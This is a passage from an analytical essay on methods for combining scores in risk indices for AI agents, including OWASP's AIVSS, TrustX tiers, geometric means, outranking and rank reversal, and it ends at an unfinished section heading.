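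The 67 percent is the share of weights, within the range somebody judged reasonable, for which the payments assistant ranks first. It is not the probability that the payments assistant is more dangerous. A different range would give a different figure. With $u$ between 0.3 and 0.5, for example, the payments assistant would always rank first.

To test an index, the OECD handbook recommends varying the weights, adding and dropping indicators, rescaling the data in different ways and trying other methods of combining the scores, though it found in 2008 that very few studies took such uncertainty into account. It cautions that a robust index isn't necessarily a sensible one. If every version of the agent index left out how sensitive an agent's data is, they could all produce the same ranking and still misplace an agent that reads medical records.

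### Stated weights and actual influence

A property's weight can also be very different from its influence on the results. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) illustrates this with a university dean who rates faculty members on publications, teaching and administrative work, with equal weights. If publication scores have a variance of 7 and the other two scores have a variance of 1 each, publications account for 78 percent of the variation in the index.

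The dean can rescale the scores so that all three have the same spread, but they may still count unequally. If people who score well on teaching also tend to score well on administration, with a correlation of 0.7, teaching accounts for 66 percent of the variation in the overall score and publications for 23 percent. (The shares overlap, so they can add up to more than 100 percent.) Although the weights are equal, a researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

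Paruolo and colleagues then examined six published indices. For each component, they estimated how much the variance of the index would fall, on average, if that component were held fixed.

| Index | Component | Stated weight | Fall in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Higher Education university ranking, 2008 | Employers' opinions | 10% | 54% |
| Times Higher Education university ranking, 2008 | Teacher–student ratio | 20% | 21% |
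| Human Development Index, 2009 | School enrollment | 11% | 81% |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | GDP per person | 33% | 84% |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources | 29% | 64% |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable world | 29% | 6% |

In the university ranking, employers' opinions had half the weight of the teacher–student ratio but more than twice the influence. In the Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare living conditions, the four components are so strongly correlated that each ranks countries in roughly the same order. Paruolo and colleagues call weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". The Sustainable Society Index has the opposite problem, because some of its components tend to fall when others rise. Two of its components have the same weight, but one has about ten times the other's influence.

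Adjusting the weights often can't close the gap. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would produce the stated importance, and four of the five indices they tried needed at least one negative weight, meaning a better score on that component would lower the total. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution with positive weights, and it required weights of 0.16 and 0.41 for those two equally important components.

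An index can avoid this gap, though. In the 2010 version of the Human Development Index, three equally weighted components had nearly equal influence, between 84 and 90 percent. Olczyk, Kuc-Czarnecka and Saltelli ran a similar analysis on the World Economic Forum's competitiveness index and found that a 2018 revision reduced the number of components with only marginal importance.

An index of AI agents would probably have this problem with irreversibility, since so few of the actions in Anthropic's data appeared to be irreversible. If almost every deployment scored 1 on that property, it would have almost no influence on the overall ranking, even with a large weight. But a regulator also cares about the rare deployment that scores high. With equal weights, the payments assistant's score of 5 makes its index a full point higher than a score of 1 would, however rare that score is. A regulator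 should therefore check both how much each property influences the ranking across all deployments and how much it raises the index of the few that score high.

### Weights in a security score for AI agents

The weights in a formula can be hard to see, as in AIVSS, a system for scoring security flaws in AI agents. AIVSS is published by OWASP, a nonprofit that produces guidance on software security. Huang (2026) announced the current draft in March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Each score applies to one flaw in one agent, but OWASP also suggests that companies use the scores, along with their own judgment, to classify whole agents as high, moderate or low risk.

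The calculation starts from the flaw's severity on CVSS, the common scale for software vulnerabilities, which runs from 0 to 10. An assessor then rates the agent on ten factors, each 0, 0.5 or 1. Autonomy is one of them, and the others include access to tools, memory that lasts between sessions, and the ability to modify itself. If $C$ is the CVSS score and $F$ the sum of the ten ratings,

$$\text{uplift} = (10 - C) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T$$

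$$\text{AIVSS score} = (C + \text{uplift}) \times M$$

The threat multiplier $T$ is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97. The mitigation factor $M$ is 1 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually steers a long-running assistant away from its goal. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1, and the factors sum to 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, which raises the score to 7.1 and moves the flaw up two bands, from "low" to "high".

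The ten factors have equal weights, so full autonomy counts as much as taking instructions in ordinary language. Both add more to the score when the flaw's CVSS score, $C$, is lower. Raising autonomy from 0 to 1 adds 1 to $F$, which adds $(10 - C) \times 0.097$ to the score before mitigation. That is 0.77 points for a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 and 0.06 points for one with a score of 9.4.

OWASP describes the features of agents as a "force multiplier" for technical flaws. But this formula adds less to a serious flaw than to a minor one, whereas a multiplier would normally add more, because the uplift only fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. This hardly matters at 9.4, where the flaw is already in the top band, but it matters more at 8.0, the score in OWASP's illustration of a database flaw that becomes catastrophic in an autonomous agent. At that score, full autonomy by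 itself adds only 0.19 points, and the factors must sum to at least 5 before the flaw moves from "high" to "critical".

Mitigation affects the score far more than autonomy does. An assessor who judges the protections to be strong multiplies the score by 0.67, which lowers a system with the highest possible ratings on all ten factors from 10 to 6.7, or "medium".

The factors also do little to the order of OWASP's ten examples, where only one pair changes places. A chain of failures across several agents goes from 7.1 to 9.4 and overtakes an impersonation attack that goes from 7.4 to 9.3. OWASP says the factors can significantly reshuffle a ranking by CVSS score, and the formula allows it. But the factor sums in the examples run only from 6.5 to 9.5, while the CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, so the factors have less influence than their weight suggests and the CVSS scores largely determine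 the order. OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks, and a wider range of agents might produce more reshuffling.

OWASP warns users not to average final scores across several flaws, because the scores are ordinal and their average would be meaningless. But $F/10$ is also an average of ten ordinal ratings. For autonomy, 0.5 means the agent acts without approval only in noncritical or test settings, and 1 means it does so in live or critical systems. Nothing shows that the step from 0.5 to 1 is the same size as the step from 0 to 0.5, or as a half-point step in the memory rating.

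OWASP defends the 0.67 for strong mitigation as a provisional value that the designers agreed on and expect to adjust as companies report how well their protections work. It also tells users to go by the severity bands and ignore decimal differences within a band, so 9.4 and 9.7 should get the same priority.

The advice about bands is sound, but it makes small errors harmless only in the middle of a band. Near a boundary, a small error can change the band. In one example, an insider corrupts an agent's memory, and the flaw scores 8.9, which is "high". If a partial rating counted as 0.6 instead of 0.5, the score would be 9.0, which is "critical". Similarly, if the assessor had rated any one factor half a step lower for the flaw in the long-running assistant, its score would have dropped from 7.1 ("high") to 6.7 ("medium").

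One way to avoid this arithmetic is to sort the flaws. An online tool, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, sorts them first by whether an assessment has confirmed that the relevant agent risk is present, and then by CVSS severity. According to its documentation, it sorts because CVSS scores are ordinal. But sorting still sets a trade-off between the two factors, and an extreme one, because no difference in severity can outweigh a confirmed agent risk. A low-severity flaw with a confirmed agent risk ranks above a critical flaw in a system that nobody has assessed yet.

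## Whether safety on one property can offset danger on another

Sorting by one factor first lets that factor override all the others. In a weighted average, by contrast, good scores on some properties can make up for a bad score on another. With equal weights, the payments assistant would still average 3.25 if its payments became easy to reverse but it started working unchecked all day. Researchers who study indices call this "compensation". *Building composite indicators using multicriteria methods* (El Gibari, Gómez and Ruiz, 2018) distinguishes methods that allow full, partial or zero compensation, and puts the weighted average in the first group.

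### From the average to the maximum

One formula covers several ways of combining scores. The power mean raises each score to a power $p$, takes the weighted average, and then undoes the power:

$$M_p = \left(w_1 s_1^p + w_2 s_2^p + \dots + w_n s_n^p\right)^{1/p}$$

The weights sum to 1. With $p = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary weighted average. With a larger $p$, high scores count for more, and as $p$ grows without limit, the result approaches the highest score. With $p$ below 1, low scores count for more. The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, but as $p$ gets close to 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which for four equally weighted properties is the fourth root of the product of their scores. The geometric mean and the maximum therefore lie on opposite sides of the average.

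| Agent | Geometric mean | Average | Power mean, $p = 2$ | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments assistant | 2.66 | 3.25 | 3.71 | 5 |
| Research agent | 2.24 | 3.00 | 3.61 | 5 |
| Coding agent | 2.71 | 2.75 | 2.78 | 3 |

The coding agent's result hardly changes until the last column because its scores are all 2 or 3. The other two agents have extreme scores, so their results depend heavily on the formula. The geometric mean puts the coding agent first, which no weighted average could do. Its lead is small, though, and the payments assistant overtakes it once $p$ rises above about 0.09, followed by the research agent at about 0.65.

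Choosing $p$ amounts to deciding how far apart the scores are. Ranking agents by the geometric mean gives the same order as averaging the logarithms of their scores, which makes the step from 1 to 2 about three times as large as the step from 4 to 5. Squaring the scores instead makes the top steps the largest. A regulator therefore still needs to know the true spacing, whichever formula they use.

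Using the maximum means nobody has to justify a weight of 0.4 rather than 0.3, because any property with a positive weight can set the result. But it also ignores every score below the highest, so an agent that scored 5 on all four properties would tie with the research agent, which cannot change anything. The maximum also makes sense only if a 5 for unchecked work is as serious as a 5 for irreversibility.

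### How the geometric mean backfires on a danger scale

In 2010, the Human Development Index, published by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), switched from the average of its health, education and income scores to their geometric mean. The average had treated the three as perfect substitutes, according to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*. With the geometric mean, a high score on one no longer makes up point for point for a low score on another, as UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. The index still used the geometric mean in 2025 (UNDP, *HDR25 Technical Notes*).

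The OECD handbook shows that the geometric mean appeals to people who compare countries because it gives governments an incentive to improve their weakest areas. A country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 has the same arithmetic mean, 6, as a country with four scores of 6, but its geometric mean is 2.14, not 6. Adding one point to one of its lowest scores raises the first country's geometric mean by 19 percent, while an extra point raises the balanced country's by only 4 percent.

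The choice between the average and the geometric mean can change real rankings considerably. On the Technology Achievement Index with equal weights, South Korea ranks fifth by the average and sixteenth by the geometric mean. Of the five leading countries that the handbook compares in detail, South Korea has the second-highest figure for patents but by far the lowest for the internet.

All of this assumes that high scores are good. On a danger scale, low scores are the safe ones, and the geometric mean gives them extra influence. The payments assistant ranks as less dangerous than the coding agent because its single score of 1, for unchecked work, lowers its result so much. A regulator who used the geometric mean to limit how much safe scores offset dangerous ones would instead let them offset more.

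The two averages also give developers opposite incentives. Suppose the developer of the payments assistant can either lower its action authority from 5 to 4, perhaps by capping the size of payments, or lower its independence from 2 to 1 by having a person approve every payment. The cap lowers the geometric mean from 2.66 to 2.51 and the approvals lower it to 2.24, so the developer gains more by improving a score that is already fairly safe. With $p = 2$, the cap lowers the result more, from 3.71 to 3.39, while the approvals lower it only to 3.61.

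UNDP's Human Poverty Index, which measured deprivation, used a power mean with $p$ above 1, as *CES function, generalised mean and Human Poverty Index* describes. High scores meant more deprivation, so this gave the worst deprivations more influence, just as the geometric mean gives low scores more influence in the Human Development Index.

Another solution is to reverse the scale before averaging. The INFORM Risk Index rates 191 countries' risk of humanitarian crises from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more danger. When its developers combine indicators with a geometric mean, they first reverse the scores so that low means dangerous, then reverse the resulting mean. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024), who audited the index for the European Commission in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*, call this a smart use of the formula because it emphasizes the higher risks.

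The same method works on the three agents. Subtracting each of the payments assistant's scores (2, 5, 5 and 1) from 6 gives 4, 1, 1 and 5. Their geometric mean is 2.11, and subtracting that from 6 gives 3.89. The research agent gets 3.76 and the coding agent 2.78. The order is the same as with the average, but the payments assistant and the research agent, which have extreme scores, are much further ahead of the coding agent.

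How far safe scores can still offset a dangerous one depends on the number that stands for the most dangerous score after the reversal. This number can't be zero, because a single 5 would then make the whole product zero, and the method would become a maximum rule for any agent with a 5. INFORM's developers use 1 on a scale up to 10. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek suggest trying 0.1, which they found made little difference to the countries' results. The change matters more for agents with extreme scores. If a 5 becomes 0.1 instead of 1, the payments assistant's result rises from 3.89 to 4.50, while the coding agent's rises by only 0.01.

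### When offsetting is right

A safe score should sometimes offset a dangerous one, as it does at the top level of the INFORM index. According to INFORM's *Methodology*, the index multiplies three danger scores, for hazard and exposure, vulnerability, and lack of coping capacity, and takes the cube root, so the risk is zero if any of the three is zero. For example, a country where tropical cyclones never occur has no cyclone risk, however poor its people or weak its emergency services.

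Multiplying scores, as the Cloud Security Alliance's risk score for AI systems also does, makes sense when a harm requires all of the properties being scored. Some harms require action authority. For example, an agent that cannot move money won't send it to the wrong account, however long it runs. So when the concern is mistaken payments, a very low score on authority ought to offset a high score on unchecked work.

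The offset doesn't work in the other direction. A short period of unchecked work is enough to send a mistaken payment, so a 1 for unchecked work shouldn't do much to offset a 5 for authority. Low authority doesn't protect against every harm either, because an agent that can only read might still report false findings that somebody acts on. A regulator who wants to allow offsets therefore has to say which property offsets which, and for which harm. A power mean can't express this, since it uses the same $p$ for every pair of properties.

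### Weights that mean importance

Munda (2011), in *Choosing Aggregation Rules for Composite Indicators*, restates a conclusion from earlier work with Michela Nardo that an index needs a non-compensatory rule in two situations. Under such a rule, a good score on one property cannot offset a bad score on another.

The first case is when people want the weights to express importance. A weight in an average sets how much of one score makes up for a loss in another, so it depends on the units. Someone may believe that protecting species matters more than economic growth without having any units in mind. Munda and Nardo conclude that people who want weights to express importance need a rule that doesn't use the sizes of the scores.

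The second case is when the acceptable trade between two properties depends on a third. The OECD handbook cites laboratory experiments in which four acidifying pollutants together harmed plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. Something similar could easily happen with agents. A regulator might accept more unchecked work in return for less independence when an agent only reads documents but refuse the same trade when it moves money, whereas an average uses one rate for both.

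Neither argument requires a regulator to give up compensation. The first doesn't apply if the regulator asks experts for rates of exchange and uses their answers that way. The second is harder to avoid, but a rule that ignores the sizes of scores also fails to capture interactions between properties. It may be simpler to write the interaction into the rule, for example by giving extra scrutiny to any agent that scores 4 or more on both authority and unchecked work.

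Munda's alternative starts by comparing systems two at a time. For each pair, the regulator gives each system the full weight of every property on which it scores higher and half the weight of every property on which the two tie. The system with more than half the total weight ranks as more dangerous. Only the order of the scores matters, so relabelling them without changing their order does not affect the comparison. Methods built on such comparisons are called outranking methods.

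With equal weights, the three agents tie, because each scores higher than each of the others on exactly two properties. If independence and unchecked work get a combined 51 percent of the weight, the research agent ranks first, the coding agent second and the payments assistant third. At 49 percent, the order reverses.

When independence and unchecked work together carry 51 percent of the weight, the coding agent ranks as more dangerous than the payments assistant. It leads by one point on independence and two on unchecked work, while the payments assistant leads by two on authority and three on irreversibility. The average would keep the payments assistant ahead until the joint weight passed 62.5 percent. If the aim is to prevent disasters, "non-compensatory" is a misleading name for this method, because it ignores the size of each lead and so lets several narrow leads outweigh one enormous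 danger.

The OECD handbook lists ignoring the size of differences as a drawback. It also warns against giving any property more than half the weight, because that property would then decide every comparison between systems that differ on it.

One remedy is a threshold below which a difference counts as a tie. Munda traces the idea to the ancient Greek puzzle of how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald. If the regulator ignores one-point differences, the coding agent loses its lead on independence, and the payments assistant ranks above it with about 62 percent of the weight. But as in the puzzle, small differences that are ignored can add up to one that counts. Agents scoring 2 and 3 tie, and so do agents scoring 3 and 4, but an agent scoring 4 ranks above one scoring 2.

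### Vetoes

A veto protects more directly against a single severe danger. El Gibari and colleagues describe ELECTRE, a family of outranking methods that began in the 1960s and uses measures called concordance and discordance. A simple version for agents would test the claim that one agent is at least as safe as another in two ways. The claim would pass the concordance test if the properties supporting it carried enough of the total weight. It would still fail the discordance test if any one property contradicted it too strongly.

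Suppose that half the weight is enough, all the weights are equal, and a three-point gap on any property is a veto. The payments assistant can't count as at least as safe as the coding agent because it scores three points higher on irreversibility. The coding agent does count as at least as safe as the payments assistant because it never scores more than two points higher on any property. Neither the research agent nor the payments assistant can count as at least as safe as the other, because there is a veto in each direction, so the method leaves the pair unranked.

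That is a reasonable answer to which agent is safer, but a regulator still has to put both in a tier. The three-point gap also relies on the assumption about spacing that outranking was supposed to avoid. El Gibari and colleagues class ELECTRE as partially compensatory because gaps too small to trigger a veto can still be offset.

A regulator who wants tiers can apply a veto to a single agent instead of a pair. A rule could place every agent that scores 5 for irreversibility in the top tier, whatever its other scores. This requires only a description of what earns a 5 and agreement that any agent fitting it deserves the heaviest duties. The regulator doesn't have to weight the properties or assume how much worse a 5 is than a 4. Giving every property such a veto amounts to assigning tiers by each agent's highest score.

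### The maximum rule in TrustX ARC

The TrustX framework puts an agent in the top tier if any of its twelve scores is a 3, however low the others are. Liu and colleagues call this a "critical dimension" approach and adopted it so that averaging couldn't hide a high score. Full autonomy, level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, also puts an agent in the top tier. A system of several agents gets the highest tier of any agent in it.

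An agent's average score never changes its tier, even though Liu and colleagues set a cut-off of 1.5 between low and medium risk. An agent with one 2 and eleven 1s averages 1.08, well below the cut-off, but still counts as medium risk. Autonomy levels 3 and 4 are supposed to raise an agent from low to medium in borderline cases, but under these rules no case is borderline.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the framework with scores for seven types of agent, which they present as typical profiles, not assessments of real products.

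| Agent type | Average | Number of 3s | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 2.33 | 4 | High |
| Tool-using agent | 2.08 | 2 | High |
| Physical system | 1.92 | 4 | High |
| Decision support | 1.42 | 1 | High |
| Transaction agent | 1.25 | 0 | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 1.17 | 0 | Medium |
| Coding assistant (autocomplete) | 1.17 | 0 | Medium |

Decision support systems illustrate the rule. They only advise, and a person makes the final decision, so they score 1 on action authority and on reversibility. But some of them handle medical or financial records and therefore score 3 on data sensitivity. That score puts them in the top tier, even though their average is below 1.5.

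Physical systems, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, are a stronger argument against using the average. They score 3 for autonomy, action authority, the scale of potential harm and irreversibility, yet their average is lower than that of tool-using agents, which score 3 only for the reach of their connections and the paths by which data can leave. This is because tool-using agents score 2 on nearly everything else, while physical systems score 1 on properties such as control over other agents. A power mean would rank physical systems first only if $p$ were above about 2.4.

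However, a cut-off on the average anywhere between 1.25 and 1.42 would separate the same high-risk types from the same medium-risk ones, so the seven profiles alone don't prove that the maximum rule is needed. The rules would give different results for an agent with one 3 and eleven 1s. Its average is 1.17, the same as an autocomplete tool's, so only the maximum rule would distinguish the two.

The rule also depends heavily on each score being right. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as systems that execute purchases and payments, but score them 1 on action authority, which is for read-only or advisory agents, instead of 3, which is for agents with full authority to execute transactions. Changing that score to 3 would raise the average only from 1.25 to 1.42, but would move transaction agents from medium to high risk. A more limited agent might deserve a 2 and stay at medium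 risk. Liu and colleagues do say that medium is arguably the lowest defensible tier for a customer-facing transaction agent, and that added features would easily push it higher.

### A crowded top tier

Four of the seven types are high risk, or five if the transaction agents are rescored, and none is low risk. The lowest tier requires a score of 1 on every property, which rules out any system that remembers a conversation or reads an internal document. The autocomplete tool misses the lowest tier for these reasons, even though it can only suggest code. This is stricter than Liu and colleagues expected, since a separate table in their framework puts autocomplete tools in the lowest tier.

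Scoring many properties makes crowding in the top tier likely. If an agent had a 10 percent chance of a 3 on each property, independently of the others, it would have a 34 percent chance of landing in the top tier with four properties and a 72 percent chance with twelve. These figures would be lower if dangerous scores tend to occur together. But adding a property can never lower an agent's tier, so the framework becomes less selective as it covers more properties.

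Mistakes accumulate in the same way. If an assessor had a 2 percent chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each property, an agent that deserves no 3s would have about a 21 percent chance of ending up in the top tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that different users may reach different results. Averaging the scores would reduce the effect of such mistakes, but it would also reduce the effect of real dangers.

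Crowding in the top tier is a problem because the tier's duties are heavy. They include third-party validation, continuous monitoring, regulatory reporting and possibly approval by the company's board. An advisory system that reads medical records would face the same duties as a surgical robot. If validators have limited time, work on the advisory system would leave them less time for the robot, and the tier wouldn't show which to validate first.

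Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their framework is too strict. They mention that Britain's National Health Service introduced software to transcribe medical consultations despite its high-risk features, and they credit the software with large gains in efficiency. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. They argue that flagging the risk early gives developers time to build safeguards, and that products that ignore governance won't survive once the rules become binding.

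The reply is persuasive that a serious risk on one property should be flagged. A company that deploys a system with access to medical records should know that the system poses a serious data risk, whatever its other scores. The reply is less persuasive that such a system should face every top-tier duty, because a flag for data sensitivity could lead to strict data controls without the tier's other requirements.

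The rule also weakens the argument about safeguards. A physical system that scores 3 on four properties stays in the same tier if its developer fixes only three of them. A decision support system that reads patient records stays in the top tier even if its developer restricts where data can go and a doctor checks every recommendation. Developers may still add these safeguards because they work or because customers ask for them, but doing so doesn't earn them a lower tier.

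A regulator could keep the principle but let fewer properties put an agent in the top tier by themselves. If only action authority and irreversibility could do so, the payments assistant would be in the top tier but the research agent would not. Liu and colleagues' decision support and tool-using agents would drop to medium risk. Anyone who worries more about leaked medical records than mistaken payments would object and want data sensitivity to be enough for the top tier too.

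## How adding or removing an agent can reverse a ranking

A rank reversal happens when two systems switch places in a ranking although neither has changed. New weights or a new formula can cause one, but so can adding an agent to the comparison group or removing one, even if the regulator keeps the same weights and formula.

Scores from 1 to 5 avoid this problem as long as assessors compare each agent with a written description. If they instead give a 5 to the most independent agent they have seen that year, each agent's score depends on the others, as it does by design in many indices.

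### How min-max scaling works

Hours and dollars have no common unit, so anyone who wants to add them in an index first has to put both on the same scale. Min-max scaling does this by setting the lowest system in the group to 0 and the highest to 1, and spacing the others in proportion:

$$\text{scaled score} = \frac{\text{value} - \text{lowest value}}{\text{highest value} - \text{lowest value}}$$

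Suppose a regulator records how many hours each agent can work unsupervised and how much it can spend, and weights the two equally. The market consists of agents X, Y and Z until a fourth, W, arrives.

| Agent | Unsupervised hours | Spending limit ($ thousands) | Index before W | Index after W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Y | 4 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W | 2 | 20 | – | 0.63 |

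Adding W moves X from below Y to above it. W raises the top of the spending scale, so the scaled score for Y's $6,000 limit drops from 1 to 0.3. X's index falls much less because most of it comes from X's hours.

Adding W effectively changes how much spending counts relative to unsupervised work. $1,000 of spending counts as much as 80 minutes of unsupervised work before W arrives, but only 24 minutes afterwards. Since X is ahead by four hours of unsupervised work and Y by $4,000 of spending, Y leads only while the highest spending limit on the market is below $8,000. To keep the old rate after W arrives, the regulator would have to raise the weight on spending from 50 to about 77 percent.

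### When a competitor's product changes an agent's tier

Suppose the law requires approval before use for every agent with an index of 0.7 or more. Y stops needing approval when W comes on the market, although Y's developer has changed nothing. W has by far the largest spending limit but scores only 0.63, so after its launch no agent on the market needs approval. If W's developer later withdraws it, Y needs approval again, and a company that kept using Y without approval would be breaking the law.

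Adding a harmless product can have the opposite effect. If X and Y are the only agents, each is highest on one property and lowest on the other, so both score 0.5. Adding Z, which can neither work alone nor spend anything, raises X to 0.67 and Y to 0.75, so Y now needs approval.

Companies would struggle to follow such a law because they couldn't calculate their own tier without their competitors' figures. They could also easily exploit it. For example, Y's developer could escape the approval requirement by registering an agent with a $20,000 limit, even if nobody ever bought that agent.

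### Belton and Gear's copied option

The best-known example of this kind of reversal is in Belton and Gear's *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (1983). It concerns the analytic hierarchy process, which can score the options as well as set the weights. The original version scales the options' scores on each criterion to sum to 1.

*Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues, 1998) restates Belton and Gear's example, which has three options and three equally weighted criteria. Belton and Gear then add an exact copy of option B.

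| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Result before the copy | Result after the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of B | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

B ranks above A until a copy of B is added, and then A ranks above B. On the first criterion, where B is strong, the copy raises the total from 11 to 20 and cuts B's share from 82 to 45 percent. On the second, where A is strong, the copy raises the total only from 11 to 12, and A still has a 75 percent share. If high scores meant danger, a developer could make its agent look safer than a competitor's by releasing the same agent again under another name.

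Belton and Gear proposed dividing by the highest score on each criterion instead of the total. B then gets 0.70 and A gets 0.67, with or without the copy, because a copy can't raise the highest score. A new agent that does raise the highest score can still reverse a ranking. When the lowest value in the group is zero, as it is for X, Y and Z, min-max scaling is the same as dividing by the highest value, so adding W also reverses X and Y under Belton and Gear's method.

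Under the original method, even a weak newcomer that copies no existing option can change a ranking. *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP* (Schoner, 1991) gives an example in which two options tie at 0.50. Adding a third option that the second dominates, because it is worse on one criterion and equal on the other, puts the first ahead of the second by 0.38 to 0.35.

### Saaty's reply

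Thomas Saaty, who invented the analytic hierarchy process, rejected the view that reversals were a defect. He and Luis Vargas answered Belton and Gear with *The legitimacy of rank reversal* (1984), and he later defended reversals at greater length in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*. He argues that rank is a human construct, not an inherent property of objects, and that people often have good reason to reorder their preferences when a new option appears.

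One of his examples is a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon because he doesn't trust the place with a steak. The waiter then mentions that the kitchen also has snails and frogs' legs. The diner hates both, but he takes them as a sign of a good restaurant and switches to steak.

Schoner agrees that the diner is being reasonable, but points out that the new dishes matter only because of the information they carry. If the waiter came back to say that the frogs' legs had run out, the diner would still want the steak. A reversal that rests on new information should therefore persist when the added option is withdrawn. The reversal of X and Y fails this test, because Y ranks first again once W is removed.

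Saaty also appeals to scarcity. In his example, a woman prefers one of two hats until the shop finds a second copy of it, and then she buys the other to avoid meeting someone dressed like her. In his calculation, the two hats start out equally rare, but the other hat counts as six times as rare once the copy appears. The judgments have therefore changed along with the set of hats. Schoner answers that if scarcity matters, it should be a criterion with its own score.

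Scarcity has little to do with danger. A mistaken $6,000 payment does the same damage whether or not another company sells an agent that can spend $20,000. A regulator who can inspect only two agents a year might reasonably drop X from the list to make room for W, but that is no reason to move X ahead of Y.

Saaty's own rules also favor a fixed standard here. He writes that when new options can arrive at any time, rank should stay the same, and the standards and weights should be set in advance. A register of AI agents fits that description. In *On the relativity of relative measures*, Millet and Saaty accept that there are many such cases, and describe one version of the process that preserves rank and one that doesn't. Saaty continued to deny that rank must always be preserved, but a regulator can reject reversals among registered agents without claiming that it must.

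### Evidence from published indices

Reversals of this kind are easy to construct, but how often they happen in practice is harder to say. *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis Theory and Tools for the SDEWES Index* (Pretolani, 2020) examines an index that ranks cities on the sustainability of their energy, water and environment systems, using min-max scaling on 35 indicators. When the index's developer added 25 cities from around the world to earlier groups from southeastern Europe and the Mediterranean, the highest or lowest value changed on 20 of the 35 indicators. A later group of 18 cities changed none of them.

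Pretolani expects reversals to be rare and considers them a minor problem when comparing cities at one time. He is more concerned about using the index to track a city's policies over decades, because the city's score could change for reasons unrelated to the city. Duties that last for years raise the same problem. A register of agents would probably resemble the first expansion more than the second, since its early entries would poorly represent the range of later products.

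Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues (2024), in *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators*, measured the effect of changing the values that count as the minimum and maximum. They kept the countries, data and weights the same, so they tested the mechanism behind these reversals but not the effect of adding a country.

Kelemen and colleagues first examined the Environmental Performance Index, which ranks 180 countries on 40 indicators. The scale for one indicator, biodiversity habitat, ran from a theoretical minimum of 0 to a maximum of 1, although the countries' actual values lay between 0.252 and 0.786. When the researchers used those two values as the ends of the scale instead, some countries rose or fell by four places in the overall ranking. The change stretched the differences between countries on that indicator and so gave it more influence, as raising its weight would have done.

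They also examined the European Commission's Digital Economy and Society Index, which includes the share of businesses that use AI. In the 2022 edition, a country needed 75 percent for full marks, while the leader, Denmark, had 24 percent. Lowering the requirement to 39 percent put Denmark ahead of Finland at the top of the whole index. France and Germany also switched places, as did Hungary and Slovakia.

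These movements are small, and most countries kept their places or stayed close to them. A swap between twelfth and thirteenth place hardly matters in a published ranking, but it would matter a great deal if a tier boundary fell between them.

### Majority cycles

A regulator could try to avoid scaling altogether by comparing agents two at a time, as Munda's method does, and counting the properties on which each scores higher. Whether X beats Y then has nothing to do with W. But the results may not form a ranking. Take three other agents, P, Q and R:

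| Agent | Independence | Action authority | Data sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 3 | 5 |

P ranks above Q on independence and data sensitivity, Q ranks above R on independence and action authority, and R ranks above P on action authority and data sensitivity. Each agent therefore ranks as more dangerous than one of the other two and less dangerous than the other. This is a majority cycle, which can also arise when people vote on three candidates.

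If P and Q were the only agents, P would rank first. Once R is added, any complete ranking must contradict at least one of the three comparisons. A regulator who chose the order Q, R, P would keep two of the comparisons but put Q above P, reversing their original order.

Changing the weights doesn't remove the cycle unless one property has at least half the total weight, and a property with more than half would decide every comparison by itself.

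### What Arrow's theorem implies

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this difficulty isn't peculiar to majority counting. His theorem concerns voters who rank candidates, but it applies equally to properties that rank agents. With three or more agents, no rule for combining the rankings can satisfy all four of these conditions:

- It always produces a complete ranking with no cycles, whatever the separate rankings are.
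- If every property ranks one agent above another, so does the combined ranking.
- The order of two agents depends only on how each property orders those two.
- No single property decides every pair on which it ranks one agent above the other.

Majority counting fails the first condition, and the AIVSS tool that sorts flaws by confirmed agent risk and then by severity fails the last one.

A rule that always put two agents in the same order, regardless of which other agents were on the market, would satisfy the third condition. So if a regulator uses only the order of the scores and insists on the other three conditions, adding a new agent must sometimes change the order of two existing ones.

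The theorem doesn't show that such cases are common. The research agent, the payments assistant and the coding agent can't form a cycle under any weights, because the coding agent comes between the other two on all four properties.

It also covers only rules that use nothing but the order of the agents on each property, so it doesn't show that every index has this defect. An average of fixed scores also uses the sizes of the gaps, so adding an agent can't change the order of two existing ones. But averaging assumes that the sizes of the gaps are meaningful. A rule that puts every agent with a 5 for irreversibility in the top tier also avoids the problem, because it compares each agent with a description instead of with other agents. Dominance avoids it by leaving some pairs unranked.

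### Fixed anchors

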